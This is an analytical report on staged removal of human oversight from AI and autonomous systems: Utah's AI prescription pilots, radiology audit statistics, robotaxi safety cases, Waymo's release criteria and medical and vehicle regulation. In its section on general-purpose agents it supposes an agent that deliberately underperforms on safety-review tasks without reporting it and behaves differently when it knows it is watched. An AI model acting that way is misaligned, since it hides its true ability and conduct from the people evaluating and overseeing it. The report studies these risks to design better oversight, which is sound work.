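A company that is about to remove its safety drivers has no record like Waymo's, so it has to let the system act alone on weaker evidence. Staged withdrawal limits the potential harm. The operator removes the human from a few cases and studies the results before removing the human from more.

### Four stages

Medical software can pass through four stages, starting with a silent trial in which nobody acts on its results. Next, the software makes the decision but a physician must approve it. After that, the software acts immediately and a physician reviews every case later. Finally, physicians review only a sample of cases.

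The table compares the stages for hypothetical software that makes a harmful error in 20 of every 1,000 patients, assuming that physicians recognise 80% of the errors in the cases they check.

| Stage, with 1,000 patients in each | Software errors that reach patients | Errors that physicians find |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 0 | 16 |
| Approval of every decision | 4 | 16 |
| Later review of every decision | 20 | 16 |
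| Later review of a 5% sample | 20 | 0.8 |

In the third stage, the software acts alone for the first time, and somebody still checks every case afterwards. This stage is therefore worth prolonging, although a company that pays for the reviews has a reason to rush it. When the next stage checks only a sample of cases, the number of errors stays the same, but physicians can call back only roughly one affected patient instead of 16.

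### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is using stages like these for AI that prescribes drugs. Since 2024 the state has been able to waive specific rules temporarily for companies that submit a detailed safety plan, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. Patients answer questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, and the software then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician.

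Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The list has nearly 200 drugs, so 250 patients is little more than one per drug. The list includes both blood thinners and hay fever tablets, so a good overall score could come mostly from drugs where a mistake does little harm.

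Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months, all in its first phase. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians supported the renewal 97% of the time.

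The 97% is biased in the software's favor because second physicians reviewed only the disputed cases, which could only raise the figure. If they had also checked the undisputed renewals and objected to one in 20, both physicians would have supported only about 86% of all the renewals. The figures are also imprecise. If each of the 250 patients had made one request, the software would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 86% to 94%.

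The physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might agree with a wrong renewal. Access to the patient's health record could reveal some of these omissions, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should require this access.

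About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate. The state did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, and the state replied that a physician was still reviewing every recommendation. Physicians will stop reviewing every recommendation when the first phase ends.

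Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. Utah was stricter with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement over Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have fallen short of the first threshold.

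Legion's first test allows at most four disagreements, so software with a true disagreement rate of 2% would pass it about 44% of the time. The second test allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000, and the same software would pass it less than 1% of the time. The second test therefore provides most of the protection, but during that test the software sends out prescriptions before a physician reviews them.

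The second phase works only if reviewers check every case. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires reviewing all of them. If physicians reviewed 100 cases instead of 1,000 and found no errors, they could rule out only error rates above 3%, instead of those above 0.3%.

### What 100 or 500 clean cases establish

Nolla's acne pilot moves through its stages faster. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, so the first two stages may cover 600 in all.

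The table assumes that physicians find no harmful errors. It applies the 95% confidence bound for a test with no failures and gives the chance that a rare harm would have appeared by then.

| | After 100 patients | After 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Highest error rate not ruled out | 3% | 0.6% |
| The same for a group making up 10% of patients | 26% | 6% |
| Chance of having seen a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
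| Chance of having seen a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

Checking 100 cases would be enough to catch software that often chooses the wrong cream, but finding no errors in them would be weak evidence that the software can handle a skin condition that looks like acne and affects one patient in 200. An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for creams, since a bad choice usually only irritates the skin. The same 500 cases would not justify letting software prescribe blood thinners.

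Physicians are unlikely to agree with all of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. The company says licensed clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations. At 96%, physicians would disagree with about four of the 100, and the chance of no disagreements would be under 2%. The state therefore needs to decide in advance which disagreements would keep the pilot in its first stage. A disagreement about which cream to prescribe is much less worrying than a physician noticing that the patient doesn't have acne.

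A prescription that a reviewer agrees with the next day may still harm the patient three weeks later. If 400 patients sign up within a fortnight, the pilot could reach its third stage before anyone knows how most of them responded. Each stage should therefore have a minimum length as well as a minimum number of patients.

### Nuro's empty driver's seat

On 24 November 2026 the self-driving company Nuro and its partner Uber announced that they had begun testing cars on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area without safety drivers. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reports that employees will take the first driverless rides and that the companies expect to open the service to the public in early 2027. In Houston, their test cars still have safety operators.

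Utah's pilots reduce the checking in stages, while Nuro increases the number of people exposed. Nuro's approach protects potential public riders, but not pedestrians and cyclists, who share the road with the cars from the first day. The employee stage can still reveal problems that supervised tests could not. A passenger whose car stops unexpectedly can no longer ask the driver why, and has to rely on a screen or contact support. Employees may cope better than the public because they know how the car is supposed to behave.

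A few months of driverless testing can't show that the cars are safe. If Nuro's cars cover 300,000 miles before the launch and are only as safe as human drivers on San Francisco streets, Waymo's benchmark implies about two injury crashes. They would still have about a 13% chance of no injury crashes and about an 89% chance of no serious-injury crashes. The testing could expose a bad fault in how the cars stop or pull over, but most of the evidence about serious crashes will come after the cars start carrying the public.

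### When nobody records the misses

Police, passengers or other drivers will usually notice if a robotaxi hits someone. But a missed tumour on a chest X-ray leaves no record when no radiologist reads the film. The hospital still learns about false alarms, because radiologists read the films that the software flags. It could therefore report fewer errors after radiologists stop reading the unflagged films, even if the software misses more disease than they did.

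Some missed cases become apparent when patients fall ill, but that can take years, and the patients may go to another hospital. An audit like the one Nash and colleagues suggest, in which radiologists re-read a random sample of cleared films, finds missed cases sooner. The sample size determines what the hospital can detect.

Suppose a hospital's software clears 100,000 films a year, and radiologists re-read 2% of them. In the past, 0.5% of cleared films turned out to show disease, close to the two in 348 that Kumar and colleagues found in England. The hospital therefore expects 10 misses among the 2,000 films it re-reads. If the miss rate hasn't changed, there is still about a 5% chance of finding 16 or more, so the hospital decides to investigate if the count reaches 16.

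If the miss rate then doubles to 1%, the expected count rises to 20, and the audit triggers the alarm about 84% of the time. The rate might instead double only in a group that makes up 5% of patients.

| | All patients | Group making up 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared films | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Films re-read | 2,000 | 100 |
| Misses expected at a rate of 0.5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Misses expected at a rate of 1% | 20 | 1 |
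| Count that triggers an investigation | 16 | 3 |
| Chance of detecting the doubling | 84% | 8% |

The audit would almost always miss the change in the smaller group. To give that group the same protection, radiologists would have to re-read 2,000 of its 5,000 films. That adds 1,900 films to the audit, which is manageable for one group. To protect 20 such groups equally well, radiologists would have to re-read 40% of all the cleared films, which would undo much of the saving in labour.

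An annual count is also slow. If the miss rate doubled in January, the software would wrongly clear an extra 500 patients by the end of the year. Monthly counts could give earlier warnings, but with about 167 films a month, each count would have only a 9% chance of detecting the doubling. Running 12 separate tests also produces more false alarms, unless the hospital makes each test stricter. A reasonable compromise is to check a running total every month, with alarm limits that account for the repeated checks.

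The calculation assumes that the re-reading radiologists find every miss. If they find 80%, the expected counts are 8 and 16, and the chance of detecting the doubling falls to about 73%. Radiologists who know that the software classified a film as normal may overlook more misses. A hospital can reduce this problem by mixing the audit films with ordinary ones and hiding the software's result.

A hospital can also re-read more of the films on which the software had the lowest confidence, and will probably find more errors per hour of work. But it still needs to select some films at random to find mistakes the software makes with high confidence. It also has to weight the results, or the extra low-confidence films will make the miss rate look higher than it is.

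### Bringing the human back

An audit protects patients only if a bad result leads to action. Utah's office can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, but that right does not establish when the office should use it. A company under pressure to keep a service running will find reasons to wait for more data. The operator and regulator should therefore agree on which audit results will require action before they remove the human.

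Some triggers apply to a single patient. Legion's software must pass a case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect, or if the patient asks for a person. This keeps part of the human fallback in place, but only for problems the software detects.

Other triggers should restore human review for a whole group or service. These include an audit count above its limit and a single serious error that engineers can reproduce, since every copy of the software may repeat it. A new type of scanner should also be a trigger, and so should a missed audit, because the hospital would then have no current evidence that the software still worked.

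Restoring the human can require less evidence than removing them, because a false alarm causes some weeks of extra work, while an undetected fault puts patients at risk for as long as it lasts. In the audit example, most hospitals should investigate at 14 misses instead of 16. The lower threshold raises the chance of detecting a doubling from 84% to 93%, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%, or about one unnecessary investigation every seven years.

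Enough radiologists also have to be available to resume the reading. If one radiologist reads 20,000 films a year, the 2% audit takes a tenth of one radiologist's time, but reading all 100,000 cleared films would take five radiologists. A hospital that has let four of them go cannot restore human reading in a week. It could keep a contract with an outside reading service or postpone less urgent films, and it should rehearse the change by occasionally switching the software off for a day.

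The remaining staff may also have lost skill, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests. Nash and colleagues propose giving radiologists a random share of normal films and having trainees give second reports on films the software has cleared. These readings could also provide audit data, though any abnormalities the trainees missed would make the software look better than it is. The problem also arises outside medicine. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners about AI in software engineering and lists the ability to sustain workforce skills among eight dimensions of trustworthy use.

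Robotaxi companies can rarely put drivers back at short notice. Cruise stopped all its driverless cars in 2023, and Zoox's cars have no steering wheel. If these companies stop driverless operation, they realistically have to suspend service, which is safe for pedestrians but leaves passengers without a ride. That may be tolerable while people have other ways to travel. It would be much harder to withdraw a prescribing app from a rural county whose last clinic had closed because patients were using it instead.

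### When the software changes

A software update weakens the evidence from earlier stages, and Doctronic's first results already gave the company a reason to make one. Physicians considered 31% of the software's referrals to them overly cautious, and one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. If the new version also approved exactly those cases, the share of requests it renewed would rise from 72% to about 81%. But a looser version might also renew some cases that did need a physician, and the earlier agreement rate would not show how many.

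Utah's office welcomed the caution and said it was not rushing to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The law professor Michelle Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a tool after adoption and faces less scrutiny than at the start. Doctronic hopes to add drugs to its list, perhaps including injections. A new drug extends the operating domain even if the software stays the same.

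Sending every small update back to the first stage would discourage companies from fixing faults. For an X-ray system, a hospital can instead run the old and new versions on the same stored films. If they disagree on 300 of 10,000 films, radiologists can read those 300 and a random sample of the rest, since both versions may be wrong about some of the films they agree on. If the new version does well, it can start at the third stage, in which radiologists review every cleared film afterwards.

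This shortcut works less well for software that talks to patients. A new version of Doctronic's software might ask a question that the old one never asked, and no stored conversation would contain the patient's answer. The company would need new conversations, with a physician approving the results again.

### General-purpose agents

An X-ray program does one task and gives a limited set of answers, whereas a general-purpose AI agent can write code, send messages and operate other software, with no fixed set of tasks or outputs. Suppose an office approves 500 of an agent's actions and finds no errors. The 0.6% upper limit on the error rate applies only if later tasks resemble those 500. But a successful trial encourages staff to give the agent new kinds of work, so removing the human may change the mix of tasks.

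An agent's effort could also depend on how people describe a task. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent completes 16% of a set of hard coding tasks when staff call them work on a new product, but only 10% when staff call the same tasks a safety review, and that it does not report doing worse work.

Someone who ran a trial using only product tasks would estimate a 16% success rate for the safety reviews too. Running more of the same trials would make that estimate more precise but no more accurate. A gap between the two kinds of task could also first appear in a new version of the agent, so finding no gap in one version would not protect a user who upgraded to the next.

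The trial may also affect how an agent behaves. In the Singapore Consensus on research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. If an agent behaves differently when a person is about to approve its work, the approval stage provides little evidence of how it will behave in later stages. Testers can partly address this by reviewing randomly chosen live tasks after the agent has finished them, without signalling beforehand which ones they will review.

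Testers can also give the agent the same task under several descriptions. They would need about 490 tasks under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 16% and 10%, assuming independent results. A 500-case pilot that described every task the same way could not detect such a gap. Testers can only try the descriptions they think of.

A more practical approach is to narrow what the agent may do alone. Nolla's software can choose only from preapproved treatments, so 500 reviewed cases are much more informative than they would be if it could prescribe anything. The ten principles for managing agents from Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues likewise include "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. A company might let an agent issue refunds of up to $50 under written rules and have staff review the first 500. If the company later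 wants the agent to negotiate with suppliers, those refunds provide almost no evidence of how well it will do so, and a person should approve each agreement until the company has evidence from the new work.

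## Safety cases and the rules for approval

A company that wants to remove its human fallback usually has several kinds of evidence, such as test results, simulated crashes, a staged trial and a plan for audits. These can't be added up because they have no common unit. Engineers often combine them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators of driverless cars have begun to build their rules around safety cases, while medical regulators still rely mainly on clinical evidence about each device.

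### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a claim, for example that a hospital can safely let software report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Its writers break that claim into smaller ones, find evidence for each, and explain why together they establish the larger claim. They should also list the doubts that would defeat each claim, which safety engineers call defeaters.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
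|---|---|---|
| The software misses no more serious disease than the present readers do | A silent trial with follow-up of patients | The follow-up was too short for missed tumours to show |
| This holds for every group that would lose its radiologist | Misses counted by age, sex and scanner | The records don't identify the group on which the software does worst |
| Staff would notice if the software became less accurate | Radiologists re-read a random sample of cleared films | The sample is too small to show a change in a small group |
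| Patients with worrying symptoms still see a doctor | A referral rule, and a check that clinics follow it | Clinics leave the symptoms off the request form |

The hospital needs all four claims to be true, so an excellent trial can't make up for a missing audit. The doubts also add up, so a reader who is 95% sure of each claim may be only 80% sure that all four are true.

Evidence can be accurate and still fail to support its claim. This happens, for example, when software in a silent trial relies on notes that clinicians will stop writing after the trial. A reviewer who only checks whether each document is correct will miss the problem.

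UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover. Favarò and colleagues, in their 2023 account of Waymo's approach, quote a definition that requires the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid for a given use and environment. The standard lists hazards and topics that a safety case must address, but it doesn't set a minimum score for a car's driving or prescribe a particular road test. It also calls for measurements that would reveal when a claim has stopped being true. For example, a company that claims its cars stop for school buses should keep counting how often they fail to stop.

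Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has published the outline of its safety case. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora supports this with claims that the vehicles drive proficiently, fail safely, keep improving and withstand misuse, and that the company is trustworthy. Outsiders can check the outline for missing topics, but they would need the underlying test results to judge whether the claims are true.

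### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company uses to decide whether a new version of its driving system is ready for driverless operation. "Absence of unreasonable risk" is the car industry's usual definition of safety, and it accepts that some risk will remain.

| Subject | Criteria |
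|---|---|
| Design and engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; rules of the road; vulnerable road users; high-severity assessment |
| Known faults and new ones | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety |

The engineering criteria mostly concern whether staff have finished the work, such as analysing each hazard and checking each requirement. The criteria for faults cover how staff rank software bugs by the worst harm each bug could plausibly cause, how quickly staff resolve serious risks, and how they watch for new ones on the road. The driving criteria come closest to addressing what would happen without a safety driver.

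Engineers estimate how many collisions a new version of the automated driving system would have per million miles at each level of severity, and compare these rates with those of human drivers. They count actual collisions and add those that simulation predicts would have happened if a safety driver had not intervened. They also consider how confident they are in the difference from human drivers, whether the new version is worse than earlier ones, and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounter.

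Suppose a new version has one injury crash in 2 million supervised miles, and simulations of what would have happened without the drivers' interventions add three more (these figures are invented). The predicted rate is 2 per million miles, well below Waymo's average human benchmark of 3.77. But with only four crashes, the true rate could be as high as 4.6 at 95% confidence. The company would need more miles, or a good reason to count miles driven with earlier versions.

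**Impeded progress.** A car that stops whenever it is unsure may rarely hit anything, but it can block an ambulance or cause a crash behind it. Waymo therefore sets target rates for improper stops, slow driving and strandings (where staff have to retrieve the car). It looks separately at stops near fast roads, delays to other vehicles, trips the car can't finish, and collisions that stopping may cause. The targets depend partly on fleet size. Waymo had published this criterion before the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when hundreds of its cars stalled.

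**Vulnerable road users.** Staff gather notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists from all the other criteria and look for clusters. They then judge qualitatively whether the car's overall behaviour around these people meets targets set for the context. This review keeps problems affecting these road users from being hidden in an average, but Favarò and colleagues do not list separate targets for children or wheelchair users.

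**High-severity assessment.** Engineers list foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, check how many their tests cover, and measure how the software performs in them. They also track how often they discover new ones. A falling discovery rate is some evidence that few remain undiscovered, provided the engineers are still looking and the cars are still driving in the same conditions. Engineers first fix the situations that exceed a certain share of their group. The published text gives this share only as "X%".

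A specialist reports on each criterion, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides whether to approve the release. The board can also limit the number of miles, divide them among cities, exclude conditions such as denser fog, or release the software to part of the fleet first. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked a release.

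This leaves much to judgement. In the collision avoidance tests that Kusano and colleagues described in 2022, the software had to do at least as well as a model of an attentive driver in every group of scenarios. The 2025 account says only that minimum scores vary between groups, so a reader can't tell whether some groups now have a lower minimum.

### Targets that outsiders cannot see

Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after agreeing on what to measure. Waiting is reasonable for an industry-wide standard, but that doesn't explain why Waymo could not publish its own current targets, which it sets before each evaluation.

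Without them, an outsider can learn little from a pass. One company could require a new version to have half the human crash rate and another could accept a rate equal to the human one, yet both could truthfully say they had met the predicted-collision criterion. Outsiders also struggle to interpret failures. Waymo's criterion for the rules of the road includes success rates for selected behaviours. When its cars illegally passed school buses in Austin, outsiders could not tell whether Waymo had left school buses off the list, set the target too low or predicted the cars' behaviour wrongly, and each mistake would need a different correction.

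Outsiders can check crash records afterwards, as the insurance industry's researchers have done. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* presents these records as the way to confirm the company's predictions. A low crash rate shows that the cars did well, but it doesn't show that the predictions were accurate. If Waymo had published its predicted rate of injury crashes for Atlanta before launching there, researchers could now compare it with the actual rate of about 7 in 8.6 million miles. A close match would be a reason to trust the company's prediction for its next city, which has no crash record yet. A company that wants to keep its targets and predictions from competitors could file them with a regulator before each evaluation.

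Other developers also struggle to decide what is safe enough. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees described practical ways to collect more scenarios and make simulators more realistic, but they reported no generally effective solution for acceptance criteria or for safety arguments about software that learns from data. One already organised evidence as a tree of claims but still found it hard to define "safe enough" in the top claim. Two said time and resources affected how much testing they could do.

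Nine interviews can't show how common these problems are. The researchers recruited seven of the nine interviewees through their own contacts, and none of the nine worked in the United States, so the sample does not include Waymo's American staff. Still, the interviews suggest that more test miles alone would not solve the problem, because a company can have plenty of data and no agreed level at which to stop testing.

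### Arguing toward the desired answer

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to launch, so they may stop once they have enough evidence that it is safe, without looking equally hard for evidence that it isn't. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their 2023 account, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

A flawed safety case contributed to the deaths of all 14 people on board a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. The safety case had failed to deal with the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that work on the safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

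Waymo separates the people who write its safety case from those who develop or run the tests. Certified safety experts write the case, the owners of each method check that it is described correctly, and a third reviewer looks for bias. This should catch some errors, including claims that a method's owner has come to take for granted. But everyone involved works inside the company, so they may share its assumptions and its interest in launching.

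The Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) recommends that regulators ask whether a safety case has passed an audit by qualified independent auditors. The American consumer group also wants companies to disclose significant risks they have not reduced. An outside audit helps only if the auditor can see raw logs and failed tests. Cruise's first written report to regulators did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and an auditor who received only that report would have missed it too. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also avoid strict ones, so it would be better for the regulator to choose.

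The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended new offences for companies that mislead regulators about safety, with criminal liability for senior managers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence to give false safety information or to withhold safety information. This can deter deliberate concealment, but it does little about sincere overconfidence, which was the problem with the Nimrod.

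### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes to market for medical devices. Most companies use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. The agency asks for reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective for its intended use, but it has no general rule that software must outperform a clinician.

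The agency authorised the retinal program IDx-DR through the De Novo route in 2018, after a trial with fixed performance thresholds. That decision created a category with its own conditions, including clinical data from the intended patients and tests of whether staff can use the device properly. Later retinal programs that meet those conditions can use the 510(k) route. These conditions are a stronger requirement than equivalence alone, but a later program can still reach the market without anyone comparing it with eye doctors who examine the same patients.

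Since 2022, American law has also let companies seek advance approval for changes to medical devices. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what harm they might do. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This suits retraining a program on images from a new camera, as long as the plan specifies the tests and the minimum scores. The changes should stay within the device's intended use, so a plan is not a way to turn software that advises radiologists into software that replaces them.

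In the European Union, a notified body reviews the clinical evidence for devices such as Oxipit's ChestLink before they can carry a CE mark. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities appoint to certify products. ChestLink is in class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes. European law requires the benefits to outweigh the risks, judged against the current state of medicine, but it doesn't set a maximum miss rate or require a device to pass separately for each group of patients.

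The EU requires companies to publish a summary of clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class. A hospital that buys a class IIb program may therefore have to ask the company for results that the certifier has already seen. The certificate also can't show how the program will perform on that hospital's own patients and scanners.

A CE mark doesn't determine who may sign a report, either. Britain's Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require a recorded clinical evaluation of every medical X-ray. An "operator", a person the employer has authorised, must do the evaluation, so autonomous reporting is illegal for now.

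Software cannot satisfy this rule with better test results, because the rule concerns who does the job, not how well it is done. The rule makes a person responsible but does not ensure that they look carefully. A radiologist who signs hundreds of reports that software has already marked as normal may catch few of its mistakes. If Parliament or ministers wanted to change the rule, they would have to decide what evidence to require and who would be responsible for a missed tumour.

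### Driverless cars in the United States

The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of obtaining approval in advance. The United States also has no federal regulation of automated driving comparable to the EU's. Permission to remove the driver therefore depends mainly on the states.

California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering a service to the public. To get a driverless test permit, a company must certify that it has tested the cars under controlled conditions resembling their operating domain and has reasonably determined that they are safe to operate there. It also needs a communication link to remote staff and a plan for dealing with the police. To carry paying passengers, a company needs a further permit from the state's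 utilities commission.

These rules set no maximum crash rate and no human benchmark. In 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a rewrite that adds a safety case and a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. A driver who matched Waymo's average human benchmark would have an 83% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, so a test with no injury crashes would be very weak evidence about injuries. The miles can still reveal frequent faults. California's main protection is its power to suspend a permit, which it used against Cruise three weeks after the crash in San Francisco.

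Zoox needed federal permission because many American vehicle standards assume that someone will use mirrors, pedals and a steering wheel, which its cars lack. On 30 July 2026 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, exempted the company from some of these standards. Motional did not need such an exemption to remove its safety drivers in Las Vegas, because its cars have steering wheels.

One legal ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. A car could satisfy that test with good crash protection and reliable brakes while its driving software still had unknown faults. According to Funk, the general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety said Zoox had offered promises with no data behind them. NHTSA has also proposed letting robotaxis operate without brake pedals, which would make it even harder to put a human driver back.

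### European and UN rules on automated driving

The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, cover the manufacturer's safety management, the traffic scenarios it must consider, its test results and the data it must report once the vehicles are in use. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that the rules never define "safety" or "risk". The rules do define unreasonable risk, as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

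That is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, but the word "overall" may allow a gain for passengers to offset a loss for cyclists.

Manufacturers also have a say in what counts as safe enough. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to a draft of the rules because it let manufacturers define the acceptance criteria for their own vehicles, and argued that authorities should set them. The adopted text includes one death per 10 million hours of operation as a suggested criterion, but manufacturers can justify a different one. To show that rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to run for 30 million hours without a death, which would take 1,500 cars more than two years of driving day and night.

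The figure of 1,500 is also the number of vehicles of one type that companies may register in the EU each year under the small-series scheme, as Europalov notes. The cap limits harm while evidence is limited, but it also slows the collection of more evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, and the European Commission now considers automated valet parking ready for large-scale use. A parking system moves slowly in a small operating domain, so developers can test it much more thoroughly than a robotaxi.

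On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports support from China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States, among others. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, record safety data and keep monitoring their vehicles. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

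UN officials did not put a number on that level. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It also describes a proposal for the official guidance under which manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard of a competent and careful driver. Two companies could therefore give different explanations, and national authorities would have to decide whether to accept them.

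There are two versions of the rules because some countries approve vehicles in advance and others, like the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, but the British government expected early 2027. The later date is more plausible for the advance-approval version, since countries have six months to object to it. Neither version automatically changes American law, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations.

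### A careful and competent driver in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. In June, the UK Department for Transport published ten draft principles in *Automated Vehicles: Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* (2026).

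The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police records are unreliable. Crash statistics also arrive too late to inform the first decision. The two Law Commissions had recorded a similar view from the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, which argued that no new transport system had ever been validly compared with its predecessor on accident rates before wide commercial use.

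The department therefore plans to judge behaviour, including how a car anticipates hazards, obeys traffic law and adjusts to the weather. British officials have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. This means cars can be tested against the standard before launch, but a driving test may reveal less about software than about a person. An examiner who sees a learner handle one junction can expect them to handle a similar one, whereas the autopilots that Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested often passed a hard test and then failed an easier version of it.

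The draft is unusually specific about comparisons with human drivers. Any human data should come from similar places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the rules. Since nobody can calculate an actual crash rate for such drivers, a model like the one Waymo uses in its simulator may be the nearest substitute.

The draft is weaker on subgroups than some of the advice behind it. The Law Commissions expected the standard to reflect the view that existing groups of road users should face no greater risk than they do now. The department likewise writes that an overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group. But its draft principle is only that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk". If driverless cars halved road deaths but raised the risk to cyclists by 2%, a minister could call the increase proportionate. Removing "disproportionate"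 would bring the principle into line with the department's own explanation.

According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027. The standard for full authorisation remains a draft until then.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its results and stop it. Many AI medical devices count as high-risk.

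This does not generally mean that a person must approve each result. The amount of oversight should match the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. The maker of an autonomous X-ray program could argue that regular audits and a way to switch it off are enough oversight. A critic could reply that people can't override a report they haven't read. The article doesn't settle this, so regulators or courts may have to.

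Under the original timetable, these duties start in August 2027 for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. They therefore do not yet apply to ChestLink. The article largely does not apply directly to driverless cars, because the Act leaves them to vehicle approval law.

### What each regime accepts

The table shows what each of these regimes requires. None requires proof that a system is better than humans in every subgroup and condition.

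| Regime and status in late 2026 | Evidence before approval | Human benchmark | Subgroups and sites | Duties after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA: in force | Clinical data or equivalence to an existing device, depending on the route | No general one | Intended patients, with no general pass mark for each group | Report serious harm; apply again for major changes outside an agreed plan |
| EU medical device law: in force | Clinical evaluation, which a notified body reviews for devices like ChestLink | No fixed one | Intended patients, with no general pass mark for each group | Monitor safety and report serious incidents |
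| UK radiation rules: in force | No evidence is enough to remove the human | Not relevant | Every medical X-ray | A person evaluates each one |
| California permits: in force, with a rewrite proposed in 2025 | The company certifies its own testing | None | The operating domain the company names | Report crashes; the state can suspend permits |
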